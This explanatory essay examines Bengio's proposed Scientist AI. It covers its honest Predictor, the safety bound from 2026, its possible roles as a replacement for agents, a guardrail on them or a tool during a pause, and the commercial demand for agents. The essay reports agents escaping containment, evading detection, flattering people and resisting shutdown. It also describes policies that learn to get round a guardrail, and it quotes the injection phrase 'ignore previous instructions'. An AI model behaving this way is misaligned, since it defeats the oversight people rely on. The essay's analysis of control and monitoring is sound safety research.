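# What Scientist AI could achieve: a replacement for AI agents, a safeguard on them, or a tool for use during a pause

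## What Scientist AI is and which roles have been proposed for it

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, conceived it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals with little human direction. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. The full system does not exist yet. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*.

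The proposal responds to the way companies train their leading models. A model first learns to imitate text that people wrote. Developers then adjust it through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded outputs more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio hypothesises that both stages led to the incidents of 2026 in which agents escaped their containment and tried to evade detection. On his account, the model picks up patterns of human goals from the text it imitates, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever human raters approve of, including flattery. He also suggests that a capable enough agent may resist shutdown without being asked to, because staying switched on helps with nearly any goal. Bengio most wants to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

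### Three properties of an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it selects moves that lead to winning. A program that sorts images simply by matching its training data is not, although a programmer who gives one category double weight has introduced a preference of a sort.

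Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to threaten human control, so removing any one of them would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its affordances are limited to outputting probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it with no goals. One restriction should be enough on this account, but they impose both because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might not hold completely.

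They also point out that a language model trained only by imitation has no goals in this sense either, yet a little surrounding code can make it behave like an agent, and the same is true of Scientist AI. "Non-agentic" therefore describes the component, but not necessarily a system built with it.

### The Predictor and its training

The core of the system is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. Language models also compute probabilities, but theirs are for which word comes next, while the Predictor's are meant to be about the world. For example, a language model may rate "flat" as a very likely next word in a certain kind of forum post about the Earth, whatever the Earth's actual shape.

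The Predictor's probability should approach what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, you start with a broad range of theories, give simpler ones more weight, and then reweight them all by how well they explain the data. If several theories remain plausible, the answer averages over them, so disagreement between them makes the probability less certain. Nobody can do this calculation exactly at this scale, so a neural network has to approximate it. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor scores each one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare this to an old arrangement in computer science, in which a trustworthy checker makes good use of advice from a source it has no reason to trust. The component that proposes statements can be wrong or even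 misleading, as long as the Predictor stays neutral.

Before training, LawZero would sort all the data into two kinds of record, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results would be recorded as facts. Everything else would be recorded as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time and place. For example, the dataset would record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is true even though his claim is false. The truth of the claim itself would be an unknown for the Predictor to estimate. If someone flooded the internet with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would mostly learn about the people making it. The sorting should also reduce the imitation of human motives, since a threat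 or a lie would enter the data as something to explain. Contextualization is one of the less finished parts of the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states what the sorting must achieve but supplies no algorithm for it. The paper also assumes that a Predictor which learns the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X" partly from measurements and proofs will apply it to subjects where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. It treats this as a premise to be tested by experiment.

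Consequence invariance is the rule that training never rewards the model for what its outputs later bring about in the world. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer on the Brazilian team who wants to forecast the result of his match correctly. He can predict a defeat and then play badly. A forecasting system can also influence the events it predicts if people act on its answers. If its developers scored it on how its published forecasts turned out, training would favour versions that pushed events towards the forecast. So LawZero would fix the dataset in advance and score the Predictor only on how well it accounts for that dataset. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, choosing between saved versions of a model by their record after release. Later events may enter a future dataset as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast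 consequences, including those of its own answers.

The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so the design surrounds it with a scaffold, ordinary program code that controls which questions it receives and how its answers are used. Any planning, searching or use of tools happens in the scaffold, where people can read and audit the instructions. The scaffold includes a guardrail, a check that estimates the harm a proposed action or answer could cause and blocks it above a set level, the harm threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a given procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor can estimate the answer, but the guardrail blocks it because the estimated risk of releasing it is too high. A developer could use the same check on an agent from another company. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to assure AI systems as a whole, treats the Predictor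 as one layer of defence that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

### What the 2026 safety result establishes

Even with an honest training target, training might by bad luck produce a Predictor that misreports risks in a harmful pattern. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses that possibility. They fix a harmful event and call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of that event beyond a set limit. Then they prove an upper bound:

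probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all the Predictors that random initialization could produce are grouped by training error, R is the share of dangerous ones in the group where that share is highest. C is the factor by which training can increase R. In an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

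The inequality is proven, but the case depends mostly on the claim that both numbers are small, which is only argued. The argument for a small R is that the harms in question require either very large errors or many errors that fit together, with the Predictor consistently underestimating danger across separate queries. Random networks almost never show such a pattern. The argument for a small C is consequence invariance. Because training receives no signal about real-world effects, nothing directly pushes it towards this pattern. Training could still produce the pattern by accident, if it correlates with features that training does reward, and the theorem assumes that this effect stays limited. Nobody has measured either number for a working system. The paper also concedes that the formal version of consequence invariance is hard to test or certify from a model's outward behaviour, and it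 assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions.

The proof is also limited because it measures danger by what the Predictor's data could reveal, which may fall short of the truth. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss it, and the theorem does not cover that case.

The result does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. These three exclusions matter most for the practical roles. The result also excludes queries that an adversary has designed to mislead the system, and settings in which several Predictors interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, lists the three main exclusions fairly. It also says that there is no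 trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is a reasonable summary within the theory, because the same training target serves both, but a buyer would still not know whether the system would cost more than an agent or do less.

### Four proposed roles

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for Scientist AI, one of which is as a tool for science. The system would form competing theories from existing data and propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. This research doesn't need an AI that acts by itself, which makes it the most developed example of a broader ambition to replace AI agents. At its launch, LawZero advertised Scientist AI as a practical alternative to "uncontrolled agentic AI systems".

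Scientist AI has also been proposed as a guardrail for the agents that companies are expected to build anyway. It would review each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it.

The remaining use proposed in 2025 is research on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Researchers would use Scientist AI to investigate whether and how anyone can build a superintelligent agent with strong assurances of safety. If they asked an ordinary AI agent instead, it might have hidden goals and give them a design with a back door they could not detect. The reason Bengio and colleagues give for building a safe superintelligence is that humanity may need one to defend itself against a rogue one.

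The fourth role comes from policy and predates the other three as a group. In his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, Bengio observed that if AI can deliver great benefits without acting autonomously, that would suggest banning powerful autonomous systems "unless proven safe". Under such a ban, or during a pause (an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown in training more capable systems), developers could still build and sell Scientist AI. According to the 2025 paper, having it ready could also help politically, because governments may find it easier to agree on restrictions if most of the benefits remain available.

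The emphasis among these roles has changed over time. In the 2023 post, Bengio mainly argued that a system which only explains the world lets people avoid the problem of aligning an AI's goals with their own. The post as first published did not include the guardrail, but the version now on his site includes it as another option. By early 2025 the guardrail was the short-term project in the research plan. Scientists who later worked at LawZero would build it by adapting existing language models while they developed the full system from scratch. In a recorded talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued for using non-agentic AI to monitor agents and said it might be a path towards safe agents. In the July 2026 press release, LawZero put guardrails first and scientific research second, and mentioned that its researchers were working on agentic extensions.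 Be Giant reports that the system's "first job" will be to evaluate the actions of models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On its home page, LawZero now talks about making frontier systems safe by design.

Scientist AI was first proposed as a replacement for agents, but its proposed role is now mostly as a safeguard on them. This change is sensible because agents are already widely used, but it means that Scientist AI has to judge material that an untrusted agent produced, possibly to mislead it. The 2026 proof does not cover adversarial inputs.

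### The conditions for success

Whether any of these roles reduces the risk depends on four conditions. First, the system has to work, meaning that the Predictor is honest and accurate enough on difficult questions to be worth consulting. Second, someone has to adopt it, whether a government, a research institute or a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Third, it has to cover the dangerous developers, because one company's safe system does not restrain an agent built by a less careful company. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that guidelines alone would not stop people who saw a military or commercial advantage. Fourth, it has to arrive before agents become capable enough to escape human control. That date is uncertain, so the 2025 plan was to prepare weaker guardrails early and stronger ones later.

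The roles depend on these conditions to different degrees. Replacing agents requires all four on a very large scale. A single safety team could use a good Predictor even if the rest of the industry ignored it, but other developers would still have to act on what the team learned. If governments managed to pass and enforce a legal restriction on agents, it could lead to adoption and coverage, and the Predictor would then mainly have to be useful enough for people to tolerate the restriction.

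## Replacing agents with a system that predicts

The most ambitious use of Scientist AI is to replace AI agents. Frontier developers would train systems that answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. If these systems could do most of what people want from AI, companies would have much less reason to build the agents that Bengio fears could escape human control.

### The research cycle

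Bengio and colleagues worked out this idea most fully for science. In their 2025 design, each competing theory has a probability, and Scientist AI proposes experiments to decide between the theories. People run or simulate the experiments, each result shifts the probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

The system ranks experiments by their expected information gain. Statisticians measure uncertainty over a set of theories by its entropy, which is one bit when two theories are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The information gain is then:

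entropy before the experiment − average entropy after it

Suppose two theories about a drug are equally likely. Treated cells have a 0.9 chance of surviving under theory A and a 0.1 chance under theory B. Treating some cells would yield about 0.53 bits of information on average, roughly half of what is needed to determine which theory is right. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the same test would yield only 0.03 bits, and if both were 0.5, it would yield nothing.

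Nobody can list and score every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to propose promising ones. They suggest a GFlowNet, a network trained to sample many good candidates, favouring the better ones, instead of always returning the single best. Another network scores the experiments, having learned to estimate information gain from simulated cases. For each case, the system picks an experiment, draws a theory according to its probability and generates an outcome that the theory would predict. It then compares how likely that outcome was under the theory with how likely it was overall. In the drug example, survival has a probability of 0.9 under theory A and 0.5 overall, so seeing it would count in A's favour. All of this happens on a computer before any lab work begins. A guardrail screens the proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments.

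Many fields might not need the full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to train smaller, specialized models. A chemistry model, for example, would have some of the larger system's skill, but its knowledge would be limited to chemistry.

Choosing experiments may not be free of goals. The network that proposes experiments learns to favour those that raise information gain, which Bengio and colleagues themselves call a reward. They also warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and phrasing each query as if the AI's own computations were outside the world the query is about.

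In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described a stricter system. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them and does not try to find out which is right, and a user cannot make it try. A month later, Bengio told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that someone could build a system on top of Scientist AI to pick informative experiments, but added that "you now enter into the realm of agentic systems". LawZero's researchers have therefore classified picking experiments as both agentic and non-agentic. I think the label matters less than the narrowness of the goal and the fact that a person decides whether to run the proposed experiment.

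### Which work fits

The cycle suits work in which the thinking is hard and the decisions are far apart. Fornasiere and colleagues give the examples of asking whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether a policy will cut carbon emissions. A drug trial takes months, so people can spend a day discussing the system's advice before starting one without adding much delay. A day's delay would also matter little to an engineer comparing bridge designs or a mathematician looking for a flaw in a proof.

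A system that only predicts is poorly suited to work in which each action depends on the result of the last one and results arrive quickly. A programming task might take 300 small steps, such as opening a file, changing a line and running a test. If a person needs a minute to read and carry out each suggestion, the task takes five hours of their time, and they may prefer to write the program themselves. Driving a car or defending a network during an attack leaves no time for a person to read and carry out suggestions. Much of what customers now pay AI companies for involves continuous action of this kind.

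Research on computers falls in between. In machine learning, for instance, an experiment is usually a program that the scaffold could run without waiting for anyone. If the scaffold also fed the result into the next query, the research cycle would run by itself. Bengio and colleagues identify this feedback as the way to turn Scientist AI into an agent, and they rule it out for the non-agentic version. The conversion is easy enough to cause trouble for any law that bans agents but permits predictors.

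### How much answers can do

Recent results suggest that a system can do a lot of intellectual work just by answering questions. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem in the set would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several correct answers wrong, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. A physicist who wants such a calculation needs only the answer, so the model does not have to take any other action in the world.

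Forecasting is even closer to the Predictor's job, since a forecaster assigns a probability to a statement about the future. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie in a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. A health ministry could make extensive use of forecasts of that quality without needing an agent.

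However, developers trained these models by imitation and reinforcement learning, so the results show that good answers are valuable, not that Scientist AI works. The reinforcement learning that LawZero rules out may even be part of why the models answer so well. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because it would have to reason through explicit steps and would learn causes, which stay the same when surface details change. LawZero has not yet tested this at the scale of a frontier model. Both kinds of test also start from a well-posed question, so neither measures the ability to work out which question to ask, which takes up much of researchers' time.

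### Turning predictions into actions

In the same interview, on 16 April 2026, Bengio said LawZero's next step after the guardrail would be an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantees as the Predictor. He conceded that his earlier presentations had focused on non-agentic systems while the world was demanding agents. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wrote that this demand had until recently been the biggest practical objection to the proposal.

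Bengio had already suggested in 2023 that the same approach might provide quantitative safety guarantees for an AI that acts, if people really needed one. When LawZero launched in June 2025, his *Introducing LawZero* described safe agents as something he aimed to explore. The 2025 paper proposed using Scientist AI to study whether anyone could build a safe superintelligent agent, but in 2026 Bengio proposed building the agent from Scientist AI itself.

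The construction starts from the fact that an honest Predictor can answer questions about actions. Someone can ask how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal, and how likely it is to cause harm. Bengio has not stated an exact rule for combining the answers, but his remarks point to a simple one:

choose the action with the highest probability of success among those whose probability of harm is at most the harm threshold

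Suppose a hospital wants to fix a security flaw in its booking system and sets the threshold at 0.01. The probabilities here are invented.

| Action | Probability of success | Probability of harm | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the live system at once | 0.90 | 0.04 | No |
| Test the patch on a copy, then install it | 0.80 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Ask the supplier to deal with it | 0.40 | 0.001 | Yes |

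The scaffold rules out the first action because 0.04 is above the threshold. Of the other two, testing the patch on a copy is more likely to succeed, so the scaffold chooses that. This choice lowers the probability of success by ten percentage points and cuts the probability of harm to an eighth. With a threshold of 0.05, the scaffold would have patched the live system, and with a threshold of 0.002 it would have contacted the supplier. Bengio regards the threshold as a choice for society, which could set it differently for different kinds of harm.

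Such an agent would have some advantages over current ones. Its goal would be written in the scaffold, where people could read it. An auditor could look up both probabilities for every action the scaffold evaluated, and an operator could lower the threshold without retraining anything.

In practice, the scaffold could not score every possible action, just as nobody can score every possible experiment. The agent would need a policy, the part that proposes what to do. Bengio wants to train one neural network as both policy and guardrail, with different questions for each job. Wiblin asked him whether such a system would be good at practical tasks, since earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what agents, including other agents, did and what happened next. These records are a plausible source of skill,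 and learning from them would avoid reinforcement learning. But systems that learn to act from recordings often get worse once their own mistakes take them into situations the recordings do not cover. Under the current design, LawZero would also have to retrain or fine-tune the system for it to retain new experience permanently.

### Whether the safety carries over

Bengio claimed in April that the Predictor and the agent version would each have an exponentially small probability of achieving a goal that is both difficult and harmful. The proof he and his colleagues published three months later covers only the Predictor behind its guardrail. They leave the safety case for agents built on the Predictor to future work.

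No later paper seems to have filled the gap. LawZero's publication list includes no work on agents built from the Predictor, but the list is incomplete and omits even the 2026 safety paper. In September 2026, *AI Safety* still described the Predictor as a non-agentic supervisor, with a separate agentic scaffold proposing actions such as installing a software patch. The claim that the guarantee extends to agents therefore rests on what Bengio said in an interview.

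The extension may not be straightforward. The existing argument depends on dangerous patterns of error being rare and on training not favoring them. An agent, however, searches through possible actions, and that search can find dangerous errors even if the Predictor has no hidden goal. If the agent considers 10,000 dangerous plans and the Predictor wrongly rates one in a thousand of them as safe, ten dangerous plans pass the check. If dangerous shortcuts also tend to be effective, one of those ten may well have the highest probability of success, and the scaffold will then choose it over thousands of safe plans.

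Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained policy could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions, and he called the fully adversarial case hopeless. He therefore wants to train the policy and the guardrail together, so that the developer could keep the policy away from actions for which the guardrail's estimates are unreliable. The Predictor would also give a confidence estimate for each answer, and the scaffold could reject an action when that confidence was low.

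That should help with errors the network can recognise as doubtful. Confident errors are harder to deal with, because a network that both proposes and checks an action may have the same blind spot each time. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident errors become very rare with enough computing power, but errors that are rare among ordinary queries can still be common among those a search picks out.

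The definition of harm also has to cover more in an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. If someone asks for the plan most likely to complete a year-long project, an honest Predictor might correctly predict that the project is more likely to finish if nobody can switch the system off. The Predictor does not have staying on as a goal, but a scaffold that simply maximised success would still choose a plan that prevents shutdown. The harm check has to block that plan, so the definition of harm has to include weakening human oversight.

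Bengio and colleagues give escape from oversight as an example of harm. They would describe harm in ordinary language and have the Predictor consider several readings of the description, so that a dangerous reading raises the estimated risk. Yet they admit that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They can reasonably say that their definition need not be perfect, because the system they analyse gives or withholds answers. An agent, however, puts the definition under that pressure whenever it looks for the most effective action that still counts as harmless.

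Small risks can also add up. In the hospital example, the chosen action had a 0.005 probability of harm, which was below the threshold. An agent that took 100 such actions, with independent risks, would have a 39% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total near 1%, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.0001, and none of the hospital's three options would meet it. Bengio and colleagues suggest spreading a fixed risk budget over a limited run of decisions, but have not worked out how. The scaffold could instead query the predictor about the whole plan at once, though the consequences of a long plan are harder to predict.

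If every option fails, the agent still needs something safe to do. A Predictor can withhold its answer, and the 2026 paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. It may not be for an agent, because the hospital's booking system stays open to attackers if nobody patches it, and a car in motorway traffic cannot safely just stop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would need a conservative default action, which someone would have to design for each setting.

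Agents also read emails and web pages that strangers wrote, some of which contain hidden instructions. Scientist AI might have an advantage here, because contextualization would record "ignore previous instructions" as something a particular source wrote, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection.

An agentic Scientist AI would still be considerably safer than an ordinary agent if its Predictor were honest. Most failures would then come from a poor estimate or a badly written definition of harm, and people can inspect both, whereas nobody can read an ordinary agent's motives. But the risk of disaster would remain much higher than the astronomically small probability that Bengio hopes to prove.

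### Two meanings of "full alternative"

Scientist AI could be a full alternative to today's agents in two senses. In 2023, Bengio proposed limiting AI to systems that "just propose scientific theories", with no goals and no actions in the world. Society would get the benefits of AI without agents, and people would take any necessary actions themselves. Under the 2026 plan, the world could have as many agents as before, but developers would train them differently. LawZero now advertises a system "without hidden goals or preferences" and does not use the word "non-agentic" on its home page. That description also fits an agent whose goal is typed into the scaffold by a user, since such a goal is not hidden.

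Without AI agents, society would have to give up some continuous work or leave it to people. The technical requirements would be lower, though, because the system would only have to give good answers. The results in physics and forecasting are encouraging for this version, and the 2026 proof applies to it, within the limits Bengio and colleagues set out.

Customers would give up much less if only the agents' training method were replaced. But the new agents would have to act about as well as existing ones, and success at answering questions is weak evidence that they would. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agentic Scientist AI would need a network and computing power comparable to the state of the art, which LawZero could not afford by itself.

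The two versions also differ in how much work it would take to misuse them. Bengio accepts that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. If the system only answered questions, that person would first have to build the machinery for it to act. An agentic Scientist AI would already have that machinery, along with any access to email, code and money its owner had granted.

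## Why customers pay for agents

Bengio conceded that the world was demanding agents, so he added an agent version to his plan. The writer Gwern Branwen had explained that demand in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, years before ChatGPT existed. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who proposed in 2011 that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI.

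He predicts that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents can act directly, so customers don't need a person to turn advice into action. Agents also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. If only the first reason holds, a non-agentic system would be less convenient than an agent but could give equally good answers. If the second also holds, its answers would be worse.

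### The human step

The first reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that the steps that stay slow limit how much you gain by speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half the time in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. The person therefore becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. If a job needs nine hours of work from software and one hour from a person, the person accounts for 10% of the time. Once the software needs only six minutes, the person accounts for 91%.

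Human involvement may also stop improving the result. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess suits his argument because the program has all the relevant information. A hospital manager or a lawyer often knows things that nobody has entered into the software.

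Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

### What companies buy now

Sales figures support this half of the argument, though agent sales are hard to separate from AI companies' other sales. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $40 billion by August, about twice the level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI удвоила темп выручки за 2026 год и превысила $40 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

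Claude Code, which plans, writes, tests and debugs software, has the clearest revenue figures of any single agent. The Chinese technology site DoNews, in *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $2.5 billion in February and, citing the data tracker TickerTrends, $15.1 billion on 10 August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly 22% of the company's revenue.

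The share for all agents is probably much higher, because the 22% leaves out both Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) and the agents that other companies build on Claude. Many of those companies pay by usage. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Some of that revenue comes from simple jobs such as summarizing documents. But an agent that reads files and runs tests for an hour uses far more computation than a chatbot answering a question, so charging by usage makes agents especially lucrative.

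Much of the enthusiasm for agents comes from programmers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on Claude on average. DoNews notes that programming suits agents unusually well because the tasks are clear and tests show whether the work is done. It also reports that Claude Code's four-week growth had slowed to 5.2% by August, after the customers who were easiest to win had signed up. Other professions may adopt agents more slowly.

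For OpenAI, the closest figures are for users. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪科技, reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its office product ChatGPT for Work together had over 40 million weekly users in October, while Codex had just over 5 million in June. OpenAI turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT desktop app in July, so some of these users may not have sought out an agent. OpenAI also says that 98% of its own staff use Codex agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*), but this is weak evidence of what outsiders would pay for. Better evidence is a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*).

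A system that only answers questions would also have to compete with products that both answer questions and carry out tasks. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so that a customer can ask a question and then assign a long task in the same conversation. Few people would pay for a separate product that only answers questions unless its answers were clearly better.

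### An hour of follow-up or ten minutes of review

Suppose a company handles customer refunds with employees who cost $60 an hour. If a question-answering system explains how to resolve a case, an employee spends an hour resolving it. If an agent resolves the case itself, the employee spends ten minutes reviewing the result. The agent cuts the cost of the employee's time from $60 to $10, saving $50 per case if both systems cost the same. These numbers are invented, but some users report gains close to sixfold. In Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said coding agents can give one engineer the productivity of four or five. Axios adds that turning a prototype into secure business software often still takes a skilled programmer.

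The savings grow with the number of cases. A company with 20 cases a month saves $1,000 a month by using the agent, and one with 1,000 cases saves $50,000, or about five full-time jobs. If connecting the agent to a company's systems costs $5,000, the smaller company recovers the money in five months and the larger one in three days.

Mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose the agent causes one more serious mistake per 1,000 cases than an employee following advice would. The expected cost per case then rises by a thousandth of whatever such a mistake costs:

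| Situation | Answer and follow-up | Agent and review | Saved by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra mistakes | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| A mistake costs $5,000 | $60 | $15 | $45 |
| A mistake costs $50,000 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| A mistake costs $500,000 | $60 | $510 | −$450 |
| No extra mistakes, but a person must examine each case for 50 minutes | $60 | $50 | $10 |

In the fourth row, handling more cases with the agent only increases the company's losses. In the last row, a law or professional rule requires someone to examine the case before signing. The hour of follow-up already includes that examination, so the requirement raises only the agent's cost.

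Buyers can't be sure which row they are in. Franzen reports that Anthropic warned it is still unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Smaller mistakes are easier to deal with. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic added deletion protection to Cowork after a user accidentally removed files. Each fix like this makes agents suitable for more work.

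The ten minutes may also be too optimistic. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and the daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average, according to company filing figures cited by Amplifying (2026). An engineer with an eight-hour day therefore has less than eleven minutes for an amount of code that took a whole day in 2024. Anthropic warns investors that human reviewers may not keep up with autonomous systems. If the review misses serious mistakes, the saving is smaller than it appears, although customers may not notice for some time.

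Employees who follow advice also make mistakes. If agents eventually make fewer, customers who want to avoid expensive mistakes will have a reason to use agents, and only the legal requirement will protect the slower product from competition. Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. That would shorten the hour of follow-up, but it would also remove much of the safety that the human step is supposed to provide.

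### Whether agents also think better

As his second reason, Gwern argues that learning to choose actions well improves intelligence, and he counts many kinds of choices as actions. A neural network can choose to concentrate on the relevant part of its input or to compute for longer on a hard problem. During training, one algorithm can pick the most useful examples, and another can search for a better network design. Outside the computer, a system can choose its next experiment.

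Choosing each test based on earlier results can save a lot of work. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 100 doses that kills a bacterial culture. Testing doses at random could take about 100 tests, while starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time takes seven. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools in principle, because an agent can always choose just to answer, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act.

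Most of these choices do not require an agent in Bengio's sense. The chemist's halving rule is a few lines of code with no preference about how the world turns out. Almost all language models focus on the relevant parts of their input, which consequence invariance allows. LawZero's own research cycle includes choosing experiments. A non-agentic system could therefore have much of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agency.

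Scientist AI could not learn by practising in the world. Gwern points to AlphaGo, the Go program, which reached professional level by predicting moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Human records also lack examples of the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them. Bengio wants Scientist AI to learn from the records of other agents, which could fill some of these gaps. This would be easiest in games, code and proofs, where a computer can check the result quickly, and harder for a robot hand or a negotiation.

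Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. Gwern later added that he was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. So a system can learn a lot from fixed data without acting. But the strongest current models were also trained with reinforcement learning. A fair test would give a predictor and an agent the same training budget and compare their answers. Nobody seems to have done this at frontier scale.

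*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. This is plausible for training that rewards success at tasks, the kind of training LawZero wants to avoid. There is much better evidence that customers want agents than that only agents can think well.

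### Where predictions sell by themselves

Some customers mainly need probabilities they can trust. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about a fifth of the statements it rates at 20% turn out to be true. Calibration matters most when each decision is expensive and someone other than the AI has to make it.

Drug discovery is a good example, and Gwern himself uses it to describe a tool AI. The system rates chemical structures as promising or not, and doctors run the trials. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and one candidate in ten succeeds, so a drug company spends an average of $200 million on trials per successful drug. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in five, it would spend $100 million.

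Insurance depends even more directly on probabilities. If a house has a 1% chance per year of flood damage costing $1 million, the insurer needs a premium of $10,000 a year to cover the expected loss. An insurer that estimates 0.5% will charge $5,000 and lose $5,000 a year on average, while one that estimates 2% will charge $20,000 and lose the customer to a competitor. A doctor could use the probability of cancer to decide whether to order a biopsy, and would still sign the order. Gwern remarks that trading is different, because a person can't act in time on advice about a stock that is worth buying for only a few microseconds.

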